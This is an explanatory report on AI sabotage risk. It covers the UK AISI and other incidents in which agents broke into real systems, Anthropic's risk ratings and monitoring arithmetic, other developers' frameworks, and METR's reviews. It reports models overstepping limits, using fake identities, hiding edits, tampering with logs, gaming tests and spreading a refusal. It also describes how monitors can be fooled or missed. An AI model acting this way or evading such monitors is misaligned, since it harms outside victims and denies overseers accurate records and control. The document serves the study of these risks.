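The UK AI Security Institute caught its own incident much faster. Its agents' misconduct began on 25 July, and its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

The institute tested seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. Unlike Irregular, it deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). The other case occurred in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (about 3%).

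In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

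An agent in the UK case also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used what it left behind. Anthropic was somewhat reassured to find neither concealment nor coordination in the four incidents from its own tests, but that reassurance does not extend to the UK case.

The test had faults. In some runs, misconfigured instructions led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going outside their limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it within those limits. The institute had not told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions.

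The institute's researchers later recreated the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it knows it is in one. This seems right, since Mythos 5 used the same claim to justify its behaviour on the real internet, where the claim was false.

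Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. If awareness explains much of the improvement, the simulated results above make the newer models look safer than they are.

### Which cases meet the definition

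The table compares each case with Anthropic's current definition, which excludes honest mistakes and misuse but includes harmful side effects of misaligned actions. The verdicts are interpretations of that wording.

| Case | Whom or what it affected | How well the definition fits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 uses others' credentials and forces code changes | Anthropic | Partly: no known link to catastrophe |
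| Mythos Preview searches for credentials and hides edits | Anthropic | Partly: it adds concealment, but no known link to catastrophe |
| Agents stop rival agents | Other agents' work | Only if that work helped to prevent a catastrophe |
| Mythos 5 disguises restricted network requests | Anthropic's restrictions | Partly: no known link to catastrophe |
| Agents spread a refusal | The shared task | Poorly: the refusal was open |
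| Claude breaks into real systems in four sets of test runs | Outside organisations | Poorly: the victims were outsiders |
| Mythos 5 targets a software project in the UK test | Outside developers | Poorly: the victims were outsiders |
| OpenAI's agents escape their sandboxes | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Closest of these cases |

The security tests produced the most obvious harm, but they don't fit the definition of sabotage well. Sabotage is an insider threat, and in these tests the models attacked outsiders. The models had also been instructed to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards of released products. Publishing malicious software to win an exercise shows that a model will harm outsiders to finish a task, but not that it would corrupt its developer's safety research. The same recklessness could lead it to do so if the research prevented it from getting a good score.

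The OpenAI case comes closest because the agents took over parts of their developer's infrastructure and tried to falsify evidence about their performance, but even its link to catastrophe is uncertain. A falsely high score on a hacking test would make a model look more dangerous than it was, which should make its developer more careful. Tampering with logs is worse because staff need accurate logs to find out what else an agent has done.

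Training may provide a stronger link between misconduct and catastrophe. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded the cheating. Misconduct that nobody stopped may therefore have helped make the model more inclined to misbehave. Anthropic's definition would cover this as a side effect even if no agent planned it, provided the resulting model made a catastrophe more likely.

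Anthropic tested the same idea by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the company's ordinary models did so.

### What the lack of confirmed sabotage can show

None of these cases is a confirmed example of sabotage along one of Anthropic's eight pathways. No investigator has reported a model that falsified safety research to protect a successor, planted a backdoor for a later model or corrupted training data to pass on a goal. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. Agents had administrator access and open internet connections for hours or days, and used them to look for answers to a test. These findings are evidence against a crude kind of misalignment, in which a model pursues its own ends whenever it gets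 the chance.

The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence that no sabotage occurred if people were likely to notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has committed sabotage. If monitoring would have exposed it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If monitoring would have exposed it only half the time, the suspicion falls to about 5%. Late discoveries therefore matter even when they turn out not to be sabotage, because they suggest that monitoring could miss sabotage too.

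The break-ins should have been fairly easy to find, because they involved thousands of suspicious actions and the models described much of what they were doing. Still, Anthropic learned of the first three only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed the fourth. The wider search found all four known incidents, but with so few cases, this shows only that it would catch at least about 47% of such incidents, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic's staff also knew about all four when they widened the search, so it was not a blind test.

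Anthropic also checked whether its regular offline monitor would have caught the first three incidents if they had happened in internal use. It would have flagged those involving Opus 4.7 and the research model, but probably not the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it had the model's reasoning text and about 50% without it. Reasoning text usually helps a monitor, but here it caused the monitor to repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors, which it built after seeing these incidents, caught the behaviour reliably.

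Earlier assurances relied on an incomplete record. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March, it was confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Nobody knew then about the January break-in by an early version. METR's statement was still accurate, since the break-in happened in a test and not in public use, but reviewers would surely have wanted to know about it.

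Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 before its release has held up less well. It rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. In the later simulations of the incidents, Opus 4.8 took a severely harmful action in 39% of runs, less than half Mythos 5's rate. Anthropic's audits had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

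Searching old transcripts also works only if they are accurate. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, and if agents can alter the transcripts, a search may miss the most important sessions.

Other developers and testers probably have undiscovered cases too. The UK institute has scanned around 40,000 of its past test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the worst.

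Nobody has found pathway-relevant sabotage, but this is much stronger evidence against noisy sabotage than against quiet sabotage. Even the search of 481 million transcripts provides little evidence about quiet sabotage, because its first stage looked for signs of internet access. A model that left an awkward result out of a safety report would have had no reason to go online. To find that kind of tampering, somebody would have to compare the report with the data or run the experiment again.

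## How monitoring evidence becomes a risk rating

Through monitoring, tests and searches, Anthropic has found a good deal of misconduct but no confirmed sabotage on any of the eight pathways. To turn that record into a rating, the company has to estimate things it can't observe, such as whether a model has an aim that nobody has noticed and whether staff would stop the model in time. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" in February 2026 and "low" in August.

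### The February 2026 argument

A developer can argue that its model is unable to do serious harm, isn't inclined to, or would be stopped by controls. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explained why none of these arguments was enough on its own for Claude Opus 4. He said that without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". Anthropic's pilot report therefore combined several partial claims. Even then, Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had neither consistent dangerous goals nor the ability to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed.

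For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made four claims:

- Its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals.
- Its alignment assessment had found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
- Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason in secret and to carry out long, complex plans, so it would struggle to do anything ambitious under the existing safeguards.

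The claim about training rested partly on the previous model, Opus 4.5, which had similar training and which people had used widely without seeing signs of a persistent hidden aim. Anthropic also argued that its training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. To check this, it gave Opus 4.5 the details of each reinforcement learning environment and asked it to score from 0 to 100 how far the task encouraged power-seeking or broad influence over the world. No environment scored above 18. METR learned in private correspondence that the check failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that people reviewed those instead.

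The remaining evidence came from attempts to create misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic's researchers had found that small changes to normal training did not easily produce a model with a coherent or subtle misaligned goal. In one project, they used heavy-handed methods to instil a hidden objective, then needed intensive further training to stop the model from revealing it when asked.

Anthropic said that no single claim was enough. An assessment that finds nothing is reassuring only if the model couldn't have gamed it. The argument against context-dependent misalignment was the weakest part of the case about motives, and it depended most on monitoring. Anthropic left the remaining risk to its safeguards, and argued that modest ones would be enough because the model's abilities were limited.

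### The eight claims of August 2026

By August, Anthropic had seen its models break into real companies, and it could no longer build its case around finding nothing wrong. The new argument starts from the models' ability to deceive and accepts that some misalignment exists. Anthropic makes eight claims, paraphrased here:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has low expected harm.
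3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely.
4. Severe, context-dependent misalignment that it doesn't know about has low expected harm.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatened a catastrophe, people and safeguards would probably prevent it.
6. If the threat came from unnoticed pervasive misalignment, they would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it.
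7. The eight pathways cover the threats well enough.
8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk.

Many of the other claims depend on the first, because most of Anthropic's evidence is that it has not seen something, which is weak evidence if a model can hide it.

To support the third claim, for example, Anthropic argues that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely". It argues that experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes that together these make it "very unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. A model that was good at concealment could have made its own assessment unreliable and, if earlier models shared the ability, the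 evidence from them could be unreliable too.

Anthropic also became less confident in its experiments with harmful training after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's misconduct in the UK institute's test, although they are directly relevant to how much harm known misalignment can do.

### Risk as a product of three factors

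Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned computations in Mythos 5 and Model 2, minus whatever people and safeguards would prevent. It deals separately with engineered misalignment and with harm outside the eight pathways. The rest belongs to one of three classes of misalignment, and the same formula applies to each:

Risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

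The table shows what Anthropic's claims supply for each factor.

| Class of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm | Fraction left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate claim | Low, allowing for how unlikely it is | Low |

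The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose known misalignment certainly exists and would do 1 unit of harm, of which safeguards would prevent 90%. It contributes 0.1 units of risk. Context-dependent misalignment has a 10% chance of existing and would do 50 units of harm, of which safeguards would prevent 80%, so it contributes 1 unit. Pervasive misalignment has only a 1% chance of existing, but it would do 1,000 units of harm and safeguards would prevent only half, so it contributes 5 units, or about 82% of the total.

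With these numbers, most of the risk comes from the class that is least likely to exist. Anthropic doesn't publish numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether this is also true of its own estimate. It could be, because Anthropic's only argument that this class adds little risk is that it is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic doesn't argue that the harm would be minor, and it has the least confidence in its safeguards against this class.

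Mowshowitz calls the formula an "accounting identity". He says it is true by definition, but he doesn't know how anyone would measure the quantities or use the sum. He's right that the formula adds no evidence, but it helps readers see which factor a piece of evidence belongs to and which factors have little evidence.

Monitoring obviously affects the last factor in the formula, but it also affects others. Anthropic uses monitoring records to argue that its models lack severe hidden misalignment, and that the misconduct it has seen is about as bad as their misconduct gets. The damage a successful act would do is the only factor that doesn't depend on how well the monitors work.

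A company can therefore underestimate every factor at once. In the example, suppose the monitors were worse than the company believed. The chance of pervasive misalignment might be 3% instead of 1%, and safeguards might leave 90% of the harm unmitigated instead of 50%. Together, these errors would mean that the risk from this class was 27 units instead of 5.

### The chain from attempt to response

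For the fraction left unmitigated, Anthropic's main argument applies only to its own internal use and covers threats that people can still reverse, except diffuse sandbagging. The argument is that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to try many times, and many of those attempts would happen where monitors operate. The monitors would probably flag at least one, and staff would then respond before the harm became permanent.

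A simple formula shows how the first three steps fit together. Let c be coverage, the chance that a given attempt comes before a monitor, and let r be recall, the chance that the monitor flags an attempt it sees. The chance of catching one attempt is then c × r, and the chance of missing it is 1 − cr. If there are n attempts and each is independent of the others, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − cr)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

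1 − (1 − cr)ⁿ

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of Anthropic's performance. With 10% coverage, 91% recall and ten attempts, the chance of at least one flag is about 61%. With 50% coverage, 90% recall and only five attempts, it is about 95%. Raising coverage helps far more here than improving an already good monitor, because even perfect recall would lift the first figure only to about 65%.

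Coverage can also be much lower than 10%. Anthropic sampled some traffic at 0.2%. At that rate, it would take about 385 independent attempts for a monitor with 90% recall to have an even chance of flagging at least one. A break-in might involve that many suspicious steps, but altering a few research results would not.

The formula underestimates the chance of detection in one respect, because a monitor that also reads the earlier steps of a session may catch an attempt in a step that was not sampled.

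The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, and it makes the formula too optimistic. A model might make all its attempts through a tool that no monitor covers, or use a kind of deception that the monitor never recognises. Whatever caused the first miss would then cause the rest. In the extreme case, ten attempts are no easier to catch than one, and the 61% falls to about 9%, while the 95% falls to 45%. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, but nobody can say where without knowing why the monitors miss attempts.

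Mowshowitz would address part of this by giving every output, however harmless it seemed, a small random chance of review, so that no kind of work was predictably exempt. This would cause some false alarms and use computing power, but it would keep coverage from falling to zero for a whole class of attempts.

The number of attempts is uncertain too. Only attempts made before the harm is done count, so if one act is enough to cause it, n is 1 and repetition gives no protection. A capable model might also wait. Mowshowitz expects models to avoid a risky strategy while they can see it would probably fail, and to start using it once it looks worthwhile, perhaps well after they gain the ability. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because it would lose opportunities for sabotage. METR replied in 2025 that such a model might want to mislead researchers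 about longer-term trends while it waited for a better chance.

A flag also has to pass the second-stage filter and reach someone who understands it in time to act. If the filter passed on only 40% of the correct flags, the 95% in the example would drop to about 63%. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible threats such as self-exfiltration, where even a correct flag may come too late.

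### From "very low" to "low"

The rating had begun to rise before August. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" in both its pilot and its Opus 4.6 report. In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

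In August Anthropic dropped the word "very" from its risk rating. It attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents, as SiliconANGLE also reported. Anthropic found those incidents only after 15 July, when the period covered by the report ends, but it was right to take them into account.

Anthropic chose a rating of "low" out of caution because it had become less certain, though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and didn't conclude that any of its main claims had failed. This was a sensible response to the break-ins. They showed that serious misconduct could go unnoticed for months, even though they didn't reveal a model with a secret aim, and much of Anthropic's argument assumes that somebody would notice such misconduct.

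Mowshowitz strongly disagrees that Anthropic could still have rated the overall risk "very low". He points out that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. He also notes that a later section of the same report retroactively changes a February rating from "very low" to "low". He would rate the risk "medium", although he thinks catastrophic harm in the near term is still clearly unlikely.

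Part of this dispute may be about words. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone has strict definitions of these risk levels, and METR's review of the pilot uses both "low" and "very low" for what seems to be the same conclusion. If Anthropic had defined "low" as, for instance, less than a one in a thousand chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, critics could argue about the number. Without such a definition, two people could agree on all the evidence and still choose different ratings. The direction in which the ratings change is more informative than the labels, since the same company made each judgement and had no obvious reason to make its own models look worse.

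### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion more readily than with the reasoning behind it. In its October 2025 review, METR accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed that the model couldn't hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Its main worry was that Opus 4 might do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, simple enough that it wouldn't appear in the text. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

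The review led to changes. An earlier version listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, a few of them new. Bowman and colleagues wrote when publishing the pilot that the report's team largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

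METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report twice because Anthropic revised it after the first review. METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March, one of the version dated 11 February and the other of a version it received on 3 March. In both, METR accepted the risk rating of "very low but not negligible". Its assessment changed most clearly on the claim about training, from "mostly agree" to "agree". In the first review, METR had objected that Anthropic concentrated on reinforcement learning, although misalignment could also come from the initial training text or from example answers.

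METR answered "uncertain" both times on whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden dangerous goals from the assessment. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the tests as artificial, and it knew of misconduct that the assessment had missed. It also thought Opus 4.6 might differ too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to provide strong assurance.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR did not expect to catch a dangerous new ability reliably. METR wanted predictions that could turn out to be wrong, such as a list of long tasks the model would fail. It also wanted Anthropic to train a model specifically to conceal its reasoning and see how well it could.

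METR accepted the rating despite these doubts about two of the four claims because it had other evidence. It had measured how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, and people had used the model publicly for weeks without a major incident. That evidence applied only to Opus 4.6 at that time, and would not automatically support the same rating for a stronger model or one that Anthropic did not release.

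METR noted in the February review that Opus 4.6 often wrote reasoning that excused an incomplete solution, for example by calling a problem "expected" or a result "directionally correct". METR thought this might show a tendency to obscure what was happening from a monitor that could read the reasoning. The corresponding list in the March review omits this minor point, but it looks more important now because, months later, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had used its reasoning to justify attacking real systems, and that the same reasoning would probably have misled its regular monitor.

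### What reviewers could see and say

For the pilot, METR saw the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and sample data from the alignment assessment. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, but couldn't publish the answers. METR judged the redactions reasonable and said the only ones material to its assessment concerned how much the models differed from their predecessors.

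For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. On balance, METR accepted all five redactions, though it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. Anthropic also disclosed privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to hide a side task. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report might contain errors.

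For the more limited October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced fuller access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. However, a reviewer with no separate evidence can test a report's reasoning much better than its facts.

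In May, METR (2026) also published original and updated reviews of how Anthropic's February company-wide report treated automated research. METR had much more access for a further review in November. That review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its findings.

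The October review relied on little evidence, and readers could see nearly all of it. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't inspect. For the sabotage rating, it would be most useful to give reviewers broad access and leave the evidence about monitoring unredacted, since a competitor would gain little from knowing how many harmful transcripts a filter had lost.

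Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can also request an outside review of a risk report. It did not request one in August, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

### Mowshowitz's objections, and Anthropic's concessions

Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic publishes these reports and says he was wrong to be sceptical of them at first. But reading the argument made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had assumed Anthropic would present the best case available and had expected a stronger one. That inference is fair if Anthropic did present its best case, but a long document that has to omit sensitive details may not contain it.

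He rejects the claim that people would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by unnoticed pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment existed, he argues, Anthropic's methods would already have failed to find it, so there would be little reason to trust them to stop it. This is his strongest point about the formula. Anthropic multiplies a low probability of pervasive misalignment by a share of harm reduced to reflect mitigation, but its safeguards probably work less well than usual in the cases where that misalignment exists. The reduction should therefore be estimated for cases where detection has already failed. Anthropic's "somewhat likely" allows for some of this, and a model that had hidden its aims in tests might still reveal them when it acted.

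He also distrusts the argument about engineered misalignment. As he understands it, Anthropic thinks few people would deliberately create a model that caused a catastrophe, because they would suffer from it too. But a person could tamper with a model for a smaller purpose, such as gaining influence or stealing secrets, and end up with something much worse than intended.

Another objection is that developers know which tests the alignment assessment will include, so they may gradually train models that do well on those tests without being safer. Anthropic's August report includes a review of its argument by Claude, which raised the same concern. A model's review of the case for its own safety provides little reassurance, but its criticisms are still worth checking.

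Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Mowshowitz directly, but its report lists several of the same problems as limitations: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models grow, and they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Mowshowitz complains that the company concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. The lower confidence behind the August rating may reflect these concessions, but Anthropic doesn't show how much each one contributed.

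### When the February argument would stop applying

Anthropic's February argument rests on assumptions that METR calls "load-bearing claims". Anthropic wrote the argument to cover Opus 4.6 and similar models that might follow, so it had to state when the argument would no longer apply. Two of the clearest limits were a SHADE-Arena score above 60%, which would suggest that a model could hide harmful side tasks, and the full automation of safety work, which would leave no people able to notice tampering.

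The argument has other conditions. Anthropic said its reasoning about training relied "crucially" on having used a similar and not much weaker model without seeing serious warning signs. It also promised to reconsider if a major government using Claude came to depend on language models for high-stakes decisions. METR wanted a further condition, that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. The judgements in the table are interpretations of the evidence up to early December 2026.

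| What would undermine the February argument | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| A SHADE-Arena score above 60% | Not on the published figures, but the measure has changed |
| Full automation of safety work | No, though people do less of the checking |
| A new model far more capable than its predecessor | Arguably yes, with Mythos Preview |
| Serious warning signs of coherent dangerous goals | No, but there have been signs of recklessness |
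| A major government's dependence on language models | Hard to tell from outside |
| Large-scale use by another major developer (METR's addition) | Unclear |

Opus 4.6 scored 18% on SHADE-Arena, but Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's results on a different measure. A fixed limit of 60% is useful only if Anthropic keeps reporting comparable scores.

Automation is closer to its limit. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic tested whether models could find the root cause of problems that its staff had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so these scores understate how much of the ordinary work models can do. Mowshowitz also infers from the report that people no longer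 do most of the company's code reviews, whereas in February they reviewed the large majority of important code. In November METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in mid-July.

The condition about predecessors was the first to fail. Two months after the February report, Mythos Preview made a leap in ability that Mowshowitz compares to several ordinary releases, so experience with Opus 4.6 was weaker evidence about it than experience with Opus 4.5 had been about Opus 4.6. As the condition required, Anthropic wrote a new assessment. Model 2 is a smaller step beyond Mythos 5, but Mythos 5's behaviour in security tests makes it a less reassuring predecessor.

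METR's proposed condition may have been in doubt from the start. In the February report, Anthropic expected major technology companies to make substantial use of Opus 4.6, "including, in some cases, other frontier AI developers". Anthropic didn't say how much those developers would use it, or for what.

One of the argument's premises was already false when Anthropic published it, because the technical error that let scoring code read Mythos Preview's reasoning text had also affected Opus 4.6. Someone had to check how the training had run to discover this, because no test score or level of automation would have revealed it.

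## How other developers, outside evaluators and laws treat this risk

OpenAI, Google and Meta also use their strongest models internally, so the conditions for sabotage exist there too. Each company's safety framework describes part of the risk, but the frameworks use different names for it and different criteria for when it becomes a concern.

### What the other companies call it

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's sabotage threat is "undermining safeguards". In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, this category covers a model that deceives its developer, colludes with the models overseeing it or plants weaknesses in a safeguard's code. OpenAI lists it as a research category, which means the company studies the problem but has not set a level at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. It does set such levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when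 it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. The framework also applies to important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what its models can do.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls this risk "instrumental reasoning" in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without further protection the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind mainly proposes to protect against this by automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. It accepts that this will no longer be enough once models can reason effectively in ways that people cannot monitor. The same version extended the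 company's safety reviews to cover large internal deployments as well as public releases, but only for models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research.

Meta was the last to address this risk. Its February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but had no category for a model acting against its own developer. The Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which replaced it in 2026, added loss of control.

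OpenAI and Google DeepMind first consider what a model can do, whereas Anthropic now first considers where models work and what they could damage there. Abilities are easier to test, but a model well below OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's threshold could still leave an unfavourable result out of a safety summary if people trusted it to write one. Anthropic's original policy, which used a research threshold, had the same weakness.

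### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

OpenAI has published more about its internal monitoring than about its definition of the risk. In March 2026 it reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misalignment, using GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning text and every tool call, and assigns a severity level. More severe cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

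As described, this monitoring is much broader and faster than Anthropic's system, which in April checked a quarter of the turns in which common agents took actions, with full context, and sent a researcher weekly summaries. This monitoring is still offline, because an agent can do a lot during a half-hour delay. IT Brief Australia reports that shorter delays could eventually allow checks before an action takes effect.

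During the system's first five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, reached the moderate level, and many of those came from staff testing the system. In the real cases, agents tried to get round restrictions, sometimes by calling other copies of themselves, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this mostly to agents being too eager to finish the task, and found no real example of sabotage or sandbagging.

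OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that they had not. This is a useful check but a fairly easy one to pass, because employees report only what they happen to notice. It can't show how often the monitor would miss something that people would also find hard to see. OpenAI uses its strongest model as the monitor, so a model may end up judging its own work, although staff say they run several monitors, including older models, over each session.

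The remaining 0.1% came mainly from unusual or local setups, so it was not a random sample of what agents do. More important, the figure covers only coding traffic. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test, and OpenAI was not running its monitors on it.

Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published comparable figures for coverage, delay or findings. The best public evidence about their monitoring comes from METR, which examined all four companies together.

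### METR's Frontier Risk Report

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave it non-public information, including how their staff used these models. METR examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission".

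To assess whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it about their own use of agents. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing the original code. Agents could finish versions of this task that would take a person weeks. They did best where progress was easy to check, such as when a program either runs correctly or doesn't. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need to last.

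To assess motive, METR collected real incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports, and cases of cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it had done to avoid detection. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no agent that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

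An agent doesn't need long-term ambitions to start a rogue deployment. *Landmark new METR report*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the findings, discusses motive in terms of why an agent would want more computing power. One simple reason is that extra computing power, or a few extra agents, would help it finish a difficult job.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Monitoring at the four companies had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. METR expected monitoring of reasoning text to work, because none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, though Anthropic had accidentally exposed reasoning text to scoring code.

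In the most direct test, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a malicious model. He was able to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But he had planned in private notes, and METR concluded that monitors reading those notes would have caught him almost immediately. A current model has to do its difficult planning in reasoning text, so it would be similarly easy to catch, but only where a monitor reads that text. Anthropic's monitors did not cover all of its agents.

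METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means and a reason to launch a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The limit on agents' ability to hide helps only once somebody has started an investigation. OpenAI staff saw signs of their agents' message board weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents that couldn't stay hidden during an investigation may still have weeks to act if the first alert doesn't lead to one.

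A model can commit sabotage without a rogue deployment, for example by falsifying a safety experiment in an ordinary session that its user has approved. If agents ran without permission for an afternoon, finished a coding task and stopped, that would meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but it would count as sabotage under Anthropic's definition only if it made a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's own rogue deployment pathway also requires a minimum of a few days, while METR's definition has no minimum duration.

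The helper agents that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster look quite like METR's minimal version, because the employee who authorised the original agent apparently did not know about them.

METR considers the exercise a better way to assess misalignment than the usual practice of evaluating one model at its public release. It studied whole companies and could examine several models and their monitors together. It can also repeat the assessment, and plans a second round. The first round covered early 2026, so it can't be used to reassure anyone about the more capable models that followed.

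### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's three weeks at Anthropic were an early version of what companies now call embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer for longer and see more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also start a rogue deployment or corrupt its successor before any release. Testing the model alone also cannot show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents.

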